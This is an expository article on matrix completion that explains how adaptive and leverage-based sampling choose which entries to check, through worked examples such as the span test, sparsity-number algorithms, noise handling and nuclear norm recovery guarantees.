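# Choosing which entries to verify when the rest must be inferred

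## Structured recovery and the choice of checks

Structured recovery is the problem of working out a large object from a small part of it. The object may be a table of numbers, a puzzle grid, a set of positions or a body of claims. Someone can look up the true value of any one part, but each lookup uses limited resources, so they can't look up every part. The problem is solvable only if some known structure relates the parts, so that a few values determine many others. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) starts with a survey in which many people left questions blank. In the table of answers, each row is a person and each column is a question. Nobody can fill in the blanks in general, but if people's answers depend on a few common factors, the filled cells give information about the empty ones.

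Often the known cells are whatever data came in, but sometimes a person can choose them. *Low-Rank Matrix and Tensor Completion via Adaptive Sampling* (Krishnamurthy and Singh, 2013) gives several examples. A recommendation service can ask a specific user about a specific item, and a network operator can measure the delay between two chosen machines. A biologist can measure one gene under one condition with a reliable assay, or buy a microarray that returns a whole column of the table. In these cases the choice of what to look up matters as much as the method for filling in the rest.

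An *entry* is one cell of a table or grid, or one claim in a set of claims. A *check*, or query, looks up an entry's true value, and the result is assumed correct unless noise is mentioned. An *inferred* entry is an unchecked entry whose value follows from the checked entries and the assumed structure.

### Three small examples

Suppose three viewers score three films on a twelve-point scale, and each viewer's scores are a fixed multiple of every other viewer's. The numbers come from *A Combinatorial Algebraic Approach for the Identifiability of Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Király and Tomioka, 2012).

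| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Cara | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Five checks settle all nine entries if they cover Ana's three scores, Ben's score for film 2 and Cara's for film 1. Ben's 4 is twice Ana's 2, so his whole row is twice hers. Cara's 4 is four times Ana's 1, so her row is 4, 8, 12.

Checking the four corners and the centre instead would leave more than one possible table. Ana's score for film 2 could be 2, which gives the true table, or 1, which gives the rows 1, 1, 3; 4, 4, 12; and 4, 4, 12. Both tables obey the rule and match all five checks. One of the corner checks is also redundant, because 1, 3 and 4 already imply the 12 in the last corner.

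That wasted check is useful for testing the fixed-multiple rule. If Cara had really given film 3 a 5, looking it up would have shown that the rule was false. The first set of five has no redundant check, so we would have inferred a 12 from it with no sign of an error. An inferred entry is only as reliable as the structure we assume, and testing that structure requires at least one redundant check.

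The second example is a Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid, where each row, each column and each 2 × 2 corner block must contain the numbers 1 to 4 once. Here the structure is a set of prohibitions, with no arithmetic in it. A revealed cell is a *clue*, and four clues can be enough:

```
1 . | . .
. . | . 2
----+----
. . | 4 .
. 3 | . .
```

The top-left block still needs a 3, which must go below the 1 because the second column already has a 3. Similar reasoning forces every remaining cell, giving the rows 1234, 3412, 2143 and 4321. Suppose we hide only the four cells of this finished grid where the first two rows cross the first and third columns. They hold 1 and 3 above 3 and 1, and swapping the 1s and 3s gives another legal grid. Twelve clues can therefore leave two solutions while four well-placed clues leave one, so we need a separate rule for choosing clues.

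The third example has four posts along a straight road. Post B stands 3 metres beyond A, C stands 2 beyond B, and D stands 4 beyond C. These differences fix the spacing but not where the row begins. Checking one position, A at 10 metres, places the others at 13, 15 and 19. A's position is then an *anchor*, a directly checked quantity that known relations link to other quantities. If nobody had measured the gap between B and C, the posts would form two groups, and each would need its own anchor.

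The posts and the ratings are more closely related than they look. *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory* (Singer and Cucuringu, 2009) applies methods for finding positions from partial distances to the completion of tables. In the ratings table, every entry is a row number times a column number. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign of the column terms turns each check into a measured difference between one row and one column. As long as no entry is zero, the checks determine the whole table exactly when they link all the rows and columns into a single connected network. The smallest such network on m rows and n columns has m + n − 1 links, which is five for the ratings. In the failed attempt, Ben and film 2 were linked to each other but not to the other rows and columns.

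### Rank and the count of free parameters

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Its *rank* is the smallest number of columns from which every column can be built as a weighted sum. The ratings table has rank 1, since every column is a multiple of (1, 2, 4). The *column space* is the set of all weighted sums of the columns, here all multiples of (1, 2, 4). The *row space* is the set of all weighted sums of the rows, here all multiples of (1, 2, 3).

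Rank 2 works in much the same way, with one more unknown. Suppose the first two columns are (1, 2, 4) and (1, 0, 1), and the third is a weighted sum of them. If checks of the third column's first two entries return 3 and 4, then the weights a and b satisfy a + b = 3 and 2a = 4, so a = 2 and b = 1, and the last entry must be 2 × 4 + 1 = 9. Here it took eight checks to infer one entry, but the share of entries that can be inferred grows quickly with the size of the matrix.

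The same reasoning gives the number of free parameters in an m × n matrix of rank r. Writing down r independent columns takes rm numbers. Each of the other n − r columns then takes r weights. The total is rm + r(n − r), or

r(m + n − r).

For the small rank-2 table this is 8. For a 500 × 500 matrix of rank 5 it is 5 × 995 = 4,975, about 2% of the 250,000 entries. This count is the minimum for any method. Candès and Tao (2009) point out in *The Power of Convex Relaxation* that with fewer checks, wherever they fall, infinitely many matrices of rank at most r can agree with all of them.

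Reaching the floor does not guarantee an answer, as the corners-and-centre example showed, even if the arrangement looks sensible. Singer and Cucuringu give a symmetric 3 × 3 table of rank 2 with rows 1, 2, 3 and 2, 5, 8 and 3, 8, 13. The table has six distinct entries, because it is symmetric, and five free parameters. If the 13 is hidden, the other five entries determine it. If the 3 is hidden instead, the rank condition becomes a quadratic equation with solutions 3 and 3.4.

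For r ≥ 2, Király and Tomioka prove that any pattern of checks that leaves out even one entry fails for some matrix of rank at most r. If the other columns span only r − 1 dimensions, the unchecked entry can take any value. They therefore exclude a vanishingly small set of exceptional matrices, and for all the rest, whether the checks suffice depends only on their positions. However, some of the excluded matrices are ones people want to find.

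### Coherence and leverage scores

The standard bad case, described by Candès and Recht, is a table of zeros with a single 1 in one corner. It has rank 1, so it has very few free parameters. Yet checking 90% of the entries at random misses the 1 one time in ten, and the checked entries then can't distinguish the table from one that is all zeros. In the worst case, recovery takes all mn checks, according to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026).

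*Coherence* measures how close a matrix comes to this. Let U be the column space, with dimension r, and let d be the number of rows. Write e_i for the column that has a 1 in row i and zeros elsewhere, and P_U e_i for its projection onto U, meaning the member of U that lies nearest to it. The squared length of that projection is 1 if U contains e_i itself, and 0 if every column in U has a zero in row i. Then

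μ(U) = (d/r) max_i ‖P_U e_i‖².

The d squared lengths add up to r, so coherence ranges from 1, when the space is spread evenly over the rows, to d/r, when the space contains a vector that is nonzero in only one row. The coherence of the row space is defined the same way, with d as the number of columns.

The *leverage score* of row i is the same expression without the maximum, (d/r)‖P_U e_i‖². *Completing Any Low-rank Matrix, Provably* (Chen, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2013) describes these scores as localised versions of coherence. With this scaling, the scores average 1 and the largest is the coherence. Other papers drop the factor d/r, including the survey *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026), which adds that the scores depend only on the subspace, so rescaling a column does not change them.

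In the ratings table, the column space consists of the multiples of (1, 2, 4). The squares of these entries, 1, 4 and 16, sum to 21, so the three projections have squared lengths 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21. Multiplying by 3 gives leverage scores of about 0.14 for Ana, 0.57 for Ben and 2.29 for Cara. The coherence is 2.29, and the maximum possible is 3.

### Passive and adaptive sampling

A 500 × 500 table that is zero everywhere except in one column, which holds +1s and −1s in no particular order, has rank 1. Its column space has coherence 1, the minimum, but its row space has coherence 500, the maximum, because all the nonzero entries are in one column. A uniform random sample of 10,000 entries, about ten times the 999 free parameters, would include about 20 from that column. Those 20 would show that the column isn't all zeros but leave about 480 of its signs unknown, and the roughly 9,980 zeros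 from other columns wouldn't help determine them. If only five cells in the column were nonzero, the sample would miss all of them about four times in five.

*Passive sampling* means fixing the set of entries to check, or the random rule that draws them, before seeing any value. *Adaptive sampling* means choosing each check based on the values already seen. On this table, an adaptive checker can read the first row, find the one non-zero entry, and read the rest of that column. This determines the whole table in 500 + 499 = 999 checks, which equals the floor. A passive checker has to choose entries without knowing which column matters. Reading 250 whole columns picked at random will include the right one half the time.

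Krishnamurthy and Singh (2018) prove this in *On the Power of Adaptivity in Matrix Completion and Approximation*. They hide one last pattern, with random signs, in one of many possible columns. Any passive plan that reads only a vanishing share of the table then has, in the limit, a worst-case chance of error of at least one half. The result covers deterministic plans, uniform random plans and plans that read entire columns. It does not formally cover plans that choose each entry by an independent coin flip, though they expect a similar bound there. Their adaptive algorithm reads selected columns in full, and it requires an incoherent column space but assumes nothing about the row space.

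Adaptive checking still depends on some assumptions. If a table is all zeros except for a single 1, reading zeros gives no clue to where the 1 is, so an adaptive checker must in the worst case read every entry. When the row and column spaces both have low coherence, each entry reveals about as much as any other, and choosing entries adaptively gains little, according to the 2013 paper by the same pair. Even then, random checks waste some effort, because every row and column needs at least one check and random draws often land in rows already covered. Covering all 500 rows takes about 3,400 random draws on average, compared with 500 deliberate ones. This coupon collector effect is why Candès and Tao put the minimum for random sampling at the order of nr log n for an n × n matrix, rather than nr.

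### How many checks, and on what assumptions

Rules for choosing checks differ in how many checks they need and what they must assume about the object. Uniform random sampling must assume that the row space and the column space both have low coherence. Under that assumption, Candès and Tao prove that a tractable computation recovers the matrix from a number of checks on the order of nr times a power of log n.

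Such guarantees describe how the number of checks grows with the size of the table, but they are little help in estimating how many a particular table needs. The 2018 paper quotes a bound for uniform sampling, due to Benjamin Recht, with a leading constant of 32. For the 500 × 500 matrix of rank 5, this bound exceeds six million checks, although the table has only 250,000 entries. Far fewer checks can be enough in practice. Panish and Villani (2025), in *Matrix Completion*, recovered the overall structure of a synthetic 300 × 300 matrix of rank 10 from 30% of its entries, or about 27,000 checks for 5,900 free parameters.

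The assumption of low coherence is harder to deal with than the number of checks. Coherence is a property of the full table, which the person choosing the checks has not seen. Király and Tomioka call conditions of this kind "usually uncheckable". Sampling rows and columns in proportion to their leverage scores would remove the need for low coherence, but the scores come from the same unseen table, so somebody has to know them already or use some of the checks to estimate them.

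## Reading in full only the columns that add something new

Krishnamurthy and Singh's adaptive algorithm reads r columns in full and needs low coherence only in the column space. Every other column is a weighted sum of those r columns, and a few of its cells are enough to find the weights. The hard part is telling from a few cells whether a column is a weighted sum of the ones already read.

A table with d rows, n columns and rank r has r(d + n − r) free parameters. A checker reads m cells in a column before deciding whether to read the rest.

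### The span test

Krishnamurthy and Singh published the algorithm in 2013 and sharpened its analysis in *On the Power of Adaptivity*, which later authors cite as a 2014 paper. The checker does the following:

1. Draw m row numbers at random. These are the test rows.
2. Go to the next column and read its cells in the test rows.
3. Look for a weighted sum of the columns already read in full that matches those m cells exactly. If there is one, apply the same weights to the full columns, fill in the rest of this column, and go back to step 2.
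4. If nothing matches, read the whole column, add it to the full columns, draw new test rows and go back to step 2.

At the start there are no full columns, so a column passes only if its test cells are all zero.

In symbols, let U be the matrix made of the full columns so far, let x be the column under test, and let the subscript Ω mean "test rows only". The best weights are

a = (U_Ωᵀ U_Ω)⁻¹ U_Ωᵀ x_Ω.

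The column passes if ‖x_Ω − U_Ω a‖² = 0, and the filled-in column is Ua.

### A table that depends on one row

*Optimal Adaptive Matrix Completion* (Ramazanli and Poczos, 2020) uses a 4 × 6 table to show how much can depend on a single column. The first column is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the other five are all (2, 2, 2, 2). The table has rank 2, so the parameter count is 2 × (4 + 6 − 2) = 16.

Suppose the checker uses rows 1 and 2 as the test rows for every column. The first column has 1 and 0 in those rows, which isn't all zeros, so the checker reads all four cells. The second column has 2 and 2. No multiple of (1, 0) gives that, so the checker reads this column in full too. The other four columns also have 2 and 2. That matches the second column with weight 1 and the first with weight 0, so the checker fills in the remaining 2s without reading them. The total is 4 + 4 + 4 × 2 = 16 checks, which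 equals the floor.

Suppose the test rows are 2 and 3. The first column shows 0 in both, so the checker takes it to be all zeros. The checker then reads the second column in full, and the other four match it. After 14 checks, the resulting table agrees with every reading, but its top-left entry is 0 when it should be 1. This wrong table has rank 1 and needs only nine checks, so five of the readings are redundant, yet they don't reveal the error. Two different test rows drawn at random from the four would include row 1, and so catch the error, only half the time.

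### Errors in one direction only

The test's only possible mistake is to pass a column that adds something new, which happens when the new part is zero on every test row. A column that is a weighted sum of the full columns always passes, because its test cells are the same weighted sum of the full columns' test cells. The checker therefore reads in full only columns that add something new, and there are at most r of these.

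Coherence limits how often that happens. The new part of a column is a vector in the column space. Scale it to length 1. Its entry in row i can't be larger than the length of the projection of e_i onto the column space, and the square of that length is at most rμ₀/d, where μ₀ is the coherence. The squared entries add up to 1, so at least d/(rμ₀) of them must be non-zero, and a randomly chosen entry is non-zero with probability at least 1/(rμ₀). With rank 5 and the lowest possible coherence, that is at least one chance in five per cell, however tall the column is. In the 4 × 6 table the coherence of the column space is 2, the maximum, so the bound guarantees only one non-zero entry, and the first column has exactly one.

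Even when a column passes the test, reconstructing it correctly also requires the full columns to be independent of one another on the test rows. Suppose the checker has found both directions in the 4 × 6 table and then draws rows 2 and 3 as the new test rows. On those rows the first full column is (0, 0) and the second is (2, 2). The third column of the table passes, but any weight on the first full column fits equally well, and the inverse in the formula does not exist.

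The checker draws new rows only after finding a new direction. If it drew fresh rows for every column, each draw would have a small chance of giving a bad set, and all n draws would need to be good, so m would have to grow with log n. With the checker's rule, one good set serves every column that passes until the next find. There can be at most r finds, so the proof has to cover only on the order of r possible failures, whatever n is. Drawing again after each find also keeps the rows independent of the columns that now make up the span, since the old rows helped to select those columns.

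### What the algorithm guarantees

Krishnamurthy and Singh prove that if

m ≥ 32 r μ₀ log²(10r²/δ),

then the algorithm recovers the whole table with probability at least 1 − δ, using dr + nm checks. The first term is the cost of the full columns and the second is the cost of the tests. The number of rows and the number of columns do not appear in the condition on m, so the share of each column that the checker has to read shrinks as the table grows.

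The constants make the guarantee useless for small tables. With rank 5, μ₀ = 1 and a 10% chance of failure, m is about 9,800 cells per column, but a column of a 500 × 500 table has only 500. In a 100,000 × 100,000 table, 9,800 cells are under 10% of each column. Recht's bound for uniform sampling requires about 42% of that table even in the most favourable case, and it also requires a row space of low coherence.

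The 2013 paper gave the bound m ≥ 36 r^(3/2) μ₀ log(2r/δ), with a chance of failure of about 4rδ. This bound grows faster with rank than the later one, but it is smaller at low ranks. At rank 5, with the same 10% chance of failure, it requires only about 3,100 cells per column. The later bound requires fewer cells once the rank is close to 200.

### The hard case for passive plans

The comparison above is between two upper bounds, so it doesn't rule out a passive plan that does as well. Krishnamurthy and Singh's passive lower bound does rule this out when the row space is coherent. The tables in its hard family differ only in the hidden pattern.

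One example is a family of 500 × 500 tables of rank 5 whose column spaces have coherence μ₀ = 2. Four of the five directions are fixed, and the checker may know them. Each sits in its own column and is constant on its own block of d/(rμ₀) = 50 rows, which leaves 300 rows free. The last direction sits in one of the remaining columns and has 50 non-zero entries among the free rows, all of the same size, with arbitrary signs. This block size keeps the coherence at 2, so the algorithm's assumption holds for every table in the family.

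A passive checker doesn't know which of the 495 columns matters. Reading part of the right column isn't enough, because each unread entry of the pattern could have either sign, and so at least two tables in the family would still fit. The best plan is then to read the 300 free cells of as many columns as the budget allows. With M checks in total, the probability of error is at least

1/2 − ⌈M / (cd)⌉ / (2(n − r)), where c = 1 − (r − 1)/(rμ₀).

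Here c, the share of rows that are free, is 0.6. With 32,500 checks, 13% of the table, a passive plan can cover 109 of the 495 columns, and the lower bound on its error is 39%. If μ₀ stays above some constant greater than 1 and the number of checks grows more slowly than d(n − r), the bound tends to 1/2. The 1/2 is generous to the passive checker because it assumes a guess between only two candidates, and there may be many more.

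An adaptive checker with the same budget does far better on this family. Testing 60 rows in each of the 500 columns takes 30,000 checks, and reading five columns in full takes another 2,500. The hidden pattern is non-zero in 50 rows, a tenth of the total, so the chance that 60 random test rows miss all of them is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. The probabilities of every way the tests could go wrong on this table add up to less than 4%.

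The passive bound is a statement about the worst table in a family, and a passive plan may do well on most tables.

### Simulations against singular value thresholding

Krishnamurthy and Singh compared their algorithm with singular value thresholding, a standard passive method. That method takes a uniform random sample and searches the tables that match it for the one with the smallest sum of singular values, a computable substitute for the lowest rank. In these experiments, the column spaces came from binary vectors, and the row spaces were either random or as coherent as possible.

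For a given number of cells read per column, the adaptive algorithm's success rate was the same across table sizes, as the theorem predicts. With singular value thresholding, the number of cells needed per column rose with log n. On 100 × 100 tables of rank 5 with maximally coherent row spaces, the adaptive algorithm succeeded and the passive method did not. The number of test cells needed grew roughly like r log r, slightly slower than the theorem's r log² r.

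In the 2013 paper, the adaptive algorithm recovered a 10,000 × 10,000 table of rank 100 in 283 seconds after reading 7% of the entries, about 3.5 times the parameter count. Singular value thresholding takes close to two hours on a table of that size, but that time comes from the paper that introduced the method, so the machines may not be comparable.

The 7% also shows how loose the theory is. It corresponds to about 600 test cells per column, whereas the 2014 condition would require about 611,000 even at the lowest possible coherence, though each column has only 10,000 cells.

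### Fewer test rows

Balcan and Zhang's *Noise-Tolerant Life-Long Matrix Completion via Adaptive Sampling* (2016) reduced the squared logarithm to a single logarithm, so that m grows like μ₀ r log(r/δ). Their proof also shows that if each row enters the test set independently, and the expected number of test rows, m, is at least 8 r μ₀ log(r/δ), then the test rows alone still have rank r with probability at least 1 − δ.

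Without noise, that condition is enough to make every test in the table correct. Suppose a column x passes because it matches some weighted sum u of the full columns on the test rows. Then x − u is a vector in the column space that is zero on all the test rows. If the test rows have rank r, the only such vector is zero, so x = u and the column adds nothing new. The checker can therefore use the same test rows for every column, as with rows 1 and 2 of the 4 × 6 table. For a 500 × 500 table of rank 5 with coherence 1 and a 10% chance of failure, this means 157 test rows and about 80,000 checks. That is still 16 times the parameter count, but unlike the earlier bounds it is smaller than the table, at just under a third of the entries.

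Balcan and Zhang also show that the remaining logarithm is unavoidable when the test rows are random. Their example is a table with r square blocks along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each block holds a single unknown number. Even a checker who knows the column space needs a test row in every block, because the cells of other blocks contain no information about that block's number. With five blocks that span the table, it takes 28 random rows to hit all five with 99% probability, while five chosen rows would be enough. The result applies to a checker who can read either random cells of a column or the whole column, but not to one who chooses the test rows.

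### The sparsest vector in place of coherence

A miss happens only if some non-zero vector in the column space is zero on every test row. The risk of a miss therefore depends on how many zeros such a vector can have, which coherence measures only indirectly. Ramazanli and Poczos count the zeros directly. Let ψ(U) be the smallest number of non-zero entries in any non-zero vector of the column space U. A non-zero vector in U has at most d − ψ(U) zeros, so a test on any d − ψ(U) + 1 rows never misses.

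When a table comes from multiplying two matrices of independent normal random numbers, ψ(U) is d − r + 1, and any r rows are enough. The total is then dr + (n − r)r, which equals the parameter count. The 4 × 6 table is at the other extreme because its column space contains (1, 0, 0, 0), which makes ψ(U) equal to 1. The rule then requires reading all four rows, or all 24 entries, although rows 1 and 2 would have been enough. A checker who doesn't already know the structure can't tell that row 1 is the important one.

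ψ(U) is also hard to obtain, because finding the sparsest vector in a space is a hard computational problem and the space here is unknown. A checker can safely use any underestimate of ψ(U), but it will need extra test rows. One option is d/(rμ₀), since ψ(U) is at least that large by the argument about squared entries.

Ramazanli and Poczos then give an algorithm that needs only the exact rank r, not ψ(U) or the coherence. The checker keeps a set R of rows and a set C of columns, both empty at first, whose crossing cells form an invertible square matrix. In each sweep, the checker reads one random unread cell in every column. If adding that cell's row to R and its column to C leaves the crossing matrix invertible, the checker reads the whole row and column and adds them to the sets. The search stops when each set has r members. By then the checker has read r full rows and r full columns,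 plus the test cells, and can infer every other entry from those rows and columns.

On the 4 × 6 table, suppose the first test cell is the top-left 1. The checker reads row 1 and column 1, which have nine cells. The next test cell, in column 2, might be in row 3. The crossing matrix of rows 1 and 3 with columns 1 and 2 has rows (1, 2) and (0, 2). Its determinant is 2, so the checker reads row 3 and column 2, which adds seven new cells. The total is 16 again.

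If the first test cells in columns 1 and 2 both fall below row 1 instead, the checker finds column 2 first and then needs a second direction. Columns 3 to 6 add nothing new, but the rank is known to be 2, so the search continues until a test cell in column 1 falls on row 1. In the worst case this takes two more sweeps and 20 to 24 checks, which is most or all of the table. The search is longer, but it gives the right answer, whereas the span test would make an undetected error.

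The bound on the total number of checks, with probability at least 1 − ε, is

r(d + n − r) + min{ 2(dn/ψ(U)) log(r/ε), 2(dn/(ψ(U)ψ(V))) (r + 2 + log(1/ε)) },

where ψ(V) is the corresponding number for the row space. The second expression inside the brackets rests on a fact about tables in general. If any column still lies outside the span of the full columns, then at least ψ(V) columns do. To see this, choose weights for the rows that give zero on every column in the span but not on the column outside it. Applying those weights to the whole table gives a non-zero vector in the row space. It has at least ψ(V) non-zero entries, and they can occur only at columns outside the span. Each sweep therefore makes at least ψ(V) attempts, and each attempt succeeds with probability at least ψ(U)/d.

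A well-spread row space can make up for a badly concentrated column space. Suppose the column space of a 500 × 500 table of rank 5 contains a vector with a single non-zero entry, giving it the maximum coherence of 100. The coherence-based algorithms would have to read the whole table. If the row space is typical, with ψ(V) = 496, the bound above comes to about 14,400 checks, or 6% of the table, for a 10% chance of failure. The row with that non-zero entry matters in nearly every column, so almost any column can reveal it.

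Ramazanli (2022), in *Lifelong Matrix Completion with Sparsity-Number*, gets the same bound from an algorithm that tests each column only once and then reads r rows in full, provided the checker has estimates of r, ψ(U) and ψ(V). His example is a 6 × 4 table of rank 1. Row 3 is (1, 3, 2, 3), row 6 is (2, 6, 4, 6), and the other rows are zero. The checker tests two cells in each of the first two columns and finds only zeros. In the third column, a test cell in row 3 shows a 2, so the checker reads the whole column and finds a 4 in row 6. At the end, it reads all of row 3. The first column has a 1 there, half of the third column's 2, so its entry in row 6 must be half of 4, which is 2. Krishnamurthy and Singh's algorithm would have filled in the first two columns with zeros and never returned to them. Reading row 3 corrects the early misses, but this method fails on the 4 × 6 table if the checker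 misses the first column, because no later column has the same direction.

### When nobody knows the rank

The rank is often unknown, and then the checker can't tell a finished search from an unlucky one. Ramazanli and Poczos add a stopping delay T. The checker stops after T sweeps in a row without finding a new direction. This costs up to Tn extra checks, and the added probability of stopping too early is at most

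e^(−T ψ(U)ψ(V)/d).

For a typical 500 × 500 table of rank 5, ψ(U) and ψ(V) are both 496, so the exponent is about −492 for T = 1 and one sweep that finds nothing new is enough to stop. If the last direction shows up in only one column, so that ψ(V) = 1, five such sweeps bring the probability down to 0.7%. If ψ(U) and ψ(V) are both 1, as in the 4 × 6 table, the exponent is only −T/d, and the checker has to read nearly the whole table before it can safely stop.

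So the confidence that a stopping rule gives depends on two numbers that the checker can't read off the table. A run of checks that finds nothing new is strong evidence if any new directions would show up in many places, and weak evidence otherwise. The checks look the same in both cases.

### Unequal costs

Checks may also differ in cost. Ramazanli and Poczos first consider the case where every cell in a column costs the same but columns differ. The checker tests the columns from cheapest to most expensive. When a test row set of the right size is available, this gives the lowest total cost among methods that read some rows in full and then some columns.

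If every cell has its own price, the natural greedy rule is to choose the cheapest rows and then the cheapest columns that add something new. This isn't always optimal. In one of their 4 × 4 examples, the greedy choice costs 32 and another choice costs 31. They prove that the greedy choice never costs more than twice the optimum, and they construct prices for which it comes arbitrarily close to twice. They also give two tables with the same prices and the same ψ(U) where the greedy choice is optimal for one but not the other, so no rule based only on the prices and ψ(U) can always find the cheapest set.

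### Noise

The test as it stands fails on noisy data. Noise pushes every column slightly out of the span, so no column matches exactly and the checker would read the whole table.

Balcan and Zhang treat two kinds of noise. In the first, every column has length 1 and an adversary may add any error of length up to ε to each. They replace the exact match with a threshold on the mismatch, proportional to √(mkε/d), where k is the number of full columns so far. The checker reads too many columns in full if the threshold is too low, and approximates columns that contain something new if it is too high.

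A threshold that is too low also lets in columns that lie only slightly outside the span of the full columns. Much of the part outside may be noise, and adding such a column would then tilt the estimated space in an arbitrary direction. The tilt is at most π/2 times the column's error divided by its angle to the existing span, so columns at large angles do little harm. With the right threshold, the checker adds only columns at an angle of at least √(20kε), and the estimated space stays within half that angle of the true one.

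Their proof bounds the resulting error in each column by 9(d/m)√(kε). This is a weak guarantee unless the noise is tiny. With k = 5 and one cell in ten tested, noise of 0.0001 gives a bound of about 2, which is uninformative for a column of length 1. Noise of 0.00000001 gives a bound of 0.02. In a simulation with 100 × 2,000 tables and noise of 0.6, their predicted error followed the trend of the actual error, but only 20% of the entries were missing.

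Ramazanli and Poczos adjust the number of test cells as they go, reading more only when a new full column lies close to the existing span. On the Hopkins 155 data, which record the paths of points on moving objects, this cut the number of readings by 8 to 12% with little change in the error. They did not use the constants from their own theorem, because with those the checker would have read every column in full.

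Krishnamurthy and Singh proposed two methods for noisy tables. The method in their 2013 paper selects columns in rounds instead of in a single pass. In each round, a column's chance of selection is proportional to the squared length of its estimated part outside the current span. The method in their later paper makes two passes. The checker first reads a few cells of each column to estimate its squared length, then divides the remaining checks among the columns in proportion to those estimates. The checker then puts zeros in the unread cells, scales up the read ones to compensate, and keeps the best rank-r approximation of the result. In simulations, this did no better than uniform sampling when all the columns had nearly the same length, and much better when a few columns were far longer than the rest. Noise also limits adaptivity itself, which is easiest to see with measured differences.

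Balcan and Zhang's other kind of noise leaves most columns exact and replaces a few with random numbers. The threshold stays at zero. A random column never matches the span, so the checker reads it in full and adds it to the full columns along with the genuine ones. The checker also counts how often each full column gets a non-zero weight in filling in a later column. Filling in a genuine column takes only other genuine columns, so a random column's count stays at zero, and at the end the checker discards every full column with a count of zero. With high probability, this recovers the clean table exactly from on the order of μ₀ r n log(r/δ) checks, as long as there are at most m − r − 1 random columns. With more, there would be as many full columns as test rows, and any column would match.

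The method needs every direction in the column space to appear in at least two columns. The 4 × 6 table violates this because no other column uses its first column. That column's count stays at zero, so the checker discards it as noise even though it is genuine. Balcan and Zhang argue that no method could avoid this without further assumptions, because a genuine column with a direction of its own looks exactly like a corrupted one.

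## Sampling rows and columns in proportion to their leverage

Uniform random sampling fails on coherent tables because important rows and columns get no more checks than unimportant ones. The span test avoids this by reading some columns in full. Chen and colleagues still sample at random, but they make the checker more likely to read a cell whose row or column has a high leverage score. They prove that with the right sampling probabilities, on the order of nr log² n checks are enough to recover any n × n table of rank r, however coherent it is.

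### Nuclear norm minimisation

Chen and colleagues infer the unread entries by nuclear norm minimisation, which means finding the smallest sum of singular values. Singular value thresholding approximates this search. Any table is a sum of rank-1 patterns at right angles to one another, and each singular value is the strength of one pattern. The rank is the number of nonzero strengths. Minimising their total, the *nuclear norm*, tends to push many of them to exactly zero.

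Nuclear norm minimisation doesn't always find the table of lowest rank. Take the 2 × 2 table with rows 1, 2 and 2, 4, which has rank 1. If the checker reads everything except the 1, the total strength is smallest when the missing entry is 1, so the method gets it right. If the checker reads everything except the 4, the only rank 1 completion is still a 4, which gives a total strength of 5. But filling in a 1 gives strengths of 3 and 1, a total of 4, so the method wrongly fills in a 1. The 4 is in the row and column with the higher leverage scores, 1.6 each against 0.4 for the others, so a checker sampling by leverage would be most likely to read it.

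### The sampling rule

Let μ_i be the leverage score of row i and ν_j that of column j, scaled as before so that each set of scores averages 1. The checker reads each cell independently with probability

p_ij = min{ c (μ_i + ν_j) r log²(2n) / n, 1 },

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the table. Chen and colleagues prove that nuclear norm minimisation then recovers the whole table, except with probability at most 5(2n)⁻¹⁰. (Every cell also needs a probability of at least n⁻¹⁰, which makes no practical difference.) The row scores add up to n and so do the column scores, so the expected number of checks is at most 2c nr log²(2n), whatever the scores are.

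For example, a 100 × 100 table in which every row is a 10 followed by ninety-nine 1s has rank 1. Its rows are all alike, so each has a score of 1. The squares of the entries in a row add up to 100 + 99 = 199, so the first column's score is 100 × 100/199, or about 50, and every other column's score is 100 × 1/199, or about 0.5. A cell's row and column scores add up to about 51.3 in the first column and 1.5 elsewhere, so the checker samples each cell in the first column about 34 times as often as any other cell.

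When the other cells each have a 3% chance of being checked, the probabilities in the first column are capped at 1, so the checker reads the whole column. This design takes about 390 checks, nearly twice the 199 free parameters, but it isn't enough, because about five of the other 99 columns would get no check. The logarithms in the rule account for this coupon collector effect, among other things.

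The two logarithms come from the proof. To show that nuclear norm minimisation picks the right table, Chen and colleagues build a *certificate*, a table that is zero on every unread cell and whose existence implies that any other table fitting the checks has a larger nuclear norm. They build it in about 20 log n rounds, using a fresh share of the checks in each, and every round at least halves the remaining error. The checks needed in each round contribute one factor of log n, and the number of rounds contributes the other.

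Like the guarantees for the span test, the formula is little use for tables of moderate size. Even if c were 1, a checker following it would read about 95% of the entries in a 500 × 500 table of rank 5 with evenly spread leverage scores.

The theorem sets only a minimum for each probability, so overestimating a score adds extra checks but does no other harm. Underestimating a score voids the guarantee. Rough estimates are therefore usable as long as they are not too low.

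### A small saving

Chen and colleagues sample in proportion to a + b, where a = μ_i r/n and b = ν_j r/n both lie between 0 and 1. *Relaxed Leverage Sampling for Low-rank Matrix Completion* (Kundu, 2015) reduces this slightly, to a + b − ab. If a and b were the probabilities of two independent events, this would be the probability that at least one of them happens. In a column with b close to 1, the checker reads nearly every cell anyway, so the row scores add almost nothing.

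The sum of a + b over all cells is 2nr, while the sum of a + b − ab is 2nr − r², the number of free parameters. Using a + b − ab instead of a + b reduces the number of checks by on the order of r² log² n. For a 500 × 500 table of rank 5, the two sums are 5,000 and 4,975, a saving of half a percent. At rank 250, the saving would be 25 percent.

Kundu tested both rules on tables made from real data, using the true leverage scores. One was a 943 × 1,682 table of film ratings, reduced to rank 10. Both rules worked with the same constant, and the relaxed rule saved about 1,000 checks out of at most 290,000. This matches the theory, but the saving is very small.

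### How far the rule is necessary

Chen and colleagues also prove a partial converse for schemes that check each cell independently and give identical rows the same probabilities, and likewise identical columns. These schemes include uniform sampling and sampling in proportion to an entry's size or its square.

Suppose somebody sets upper limits μ_i and ν_j on the scores. For many such sets of limits there is a hard table for which, if even one cell has a probability below

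(μ_i + ν_j) r log(n/2) / (4n),

then with probability at least 1/n infinitely many other tables within the same limits agree with all the checks. No method can then tell which table is the right one. Leveraged sampling keeps the chance of failure below 1/n with one more factor of log n than this, so the rule is necessary up to a single logarithm. If a one-in-four chance of failure is acceptable, the gap can be two logarithms.

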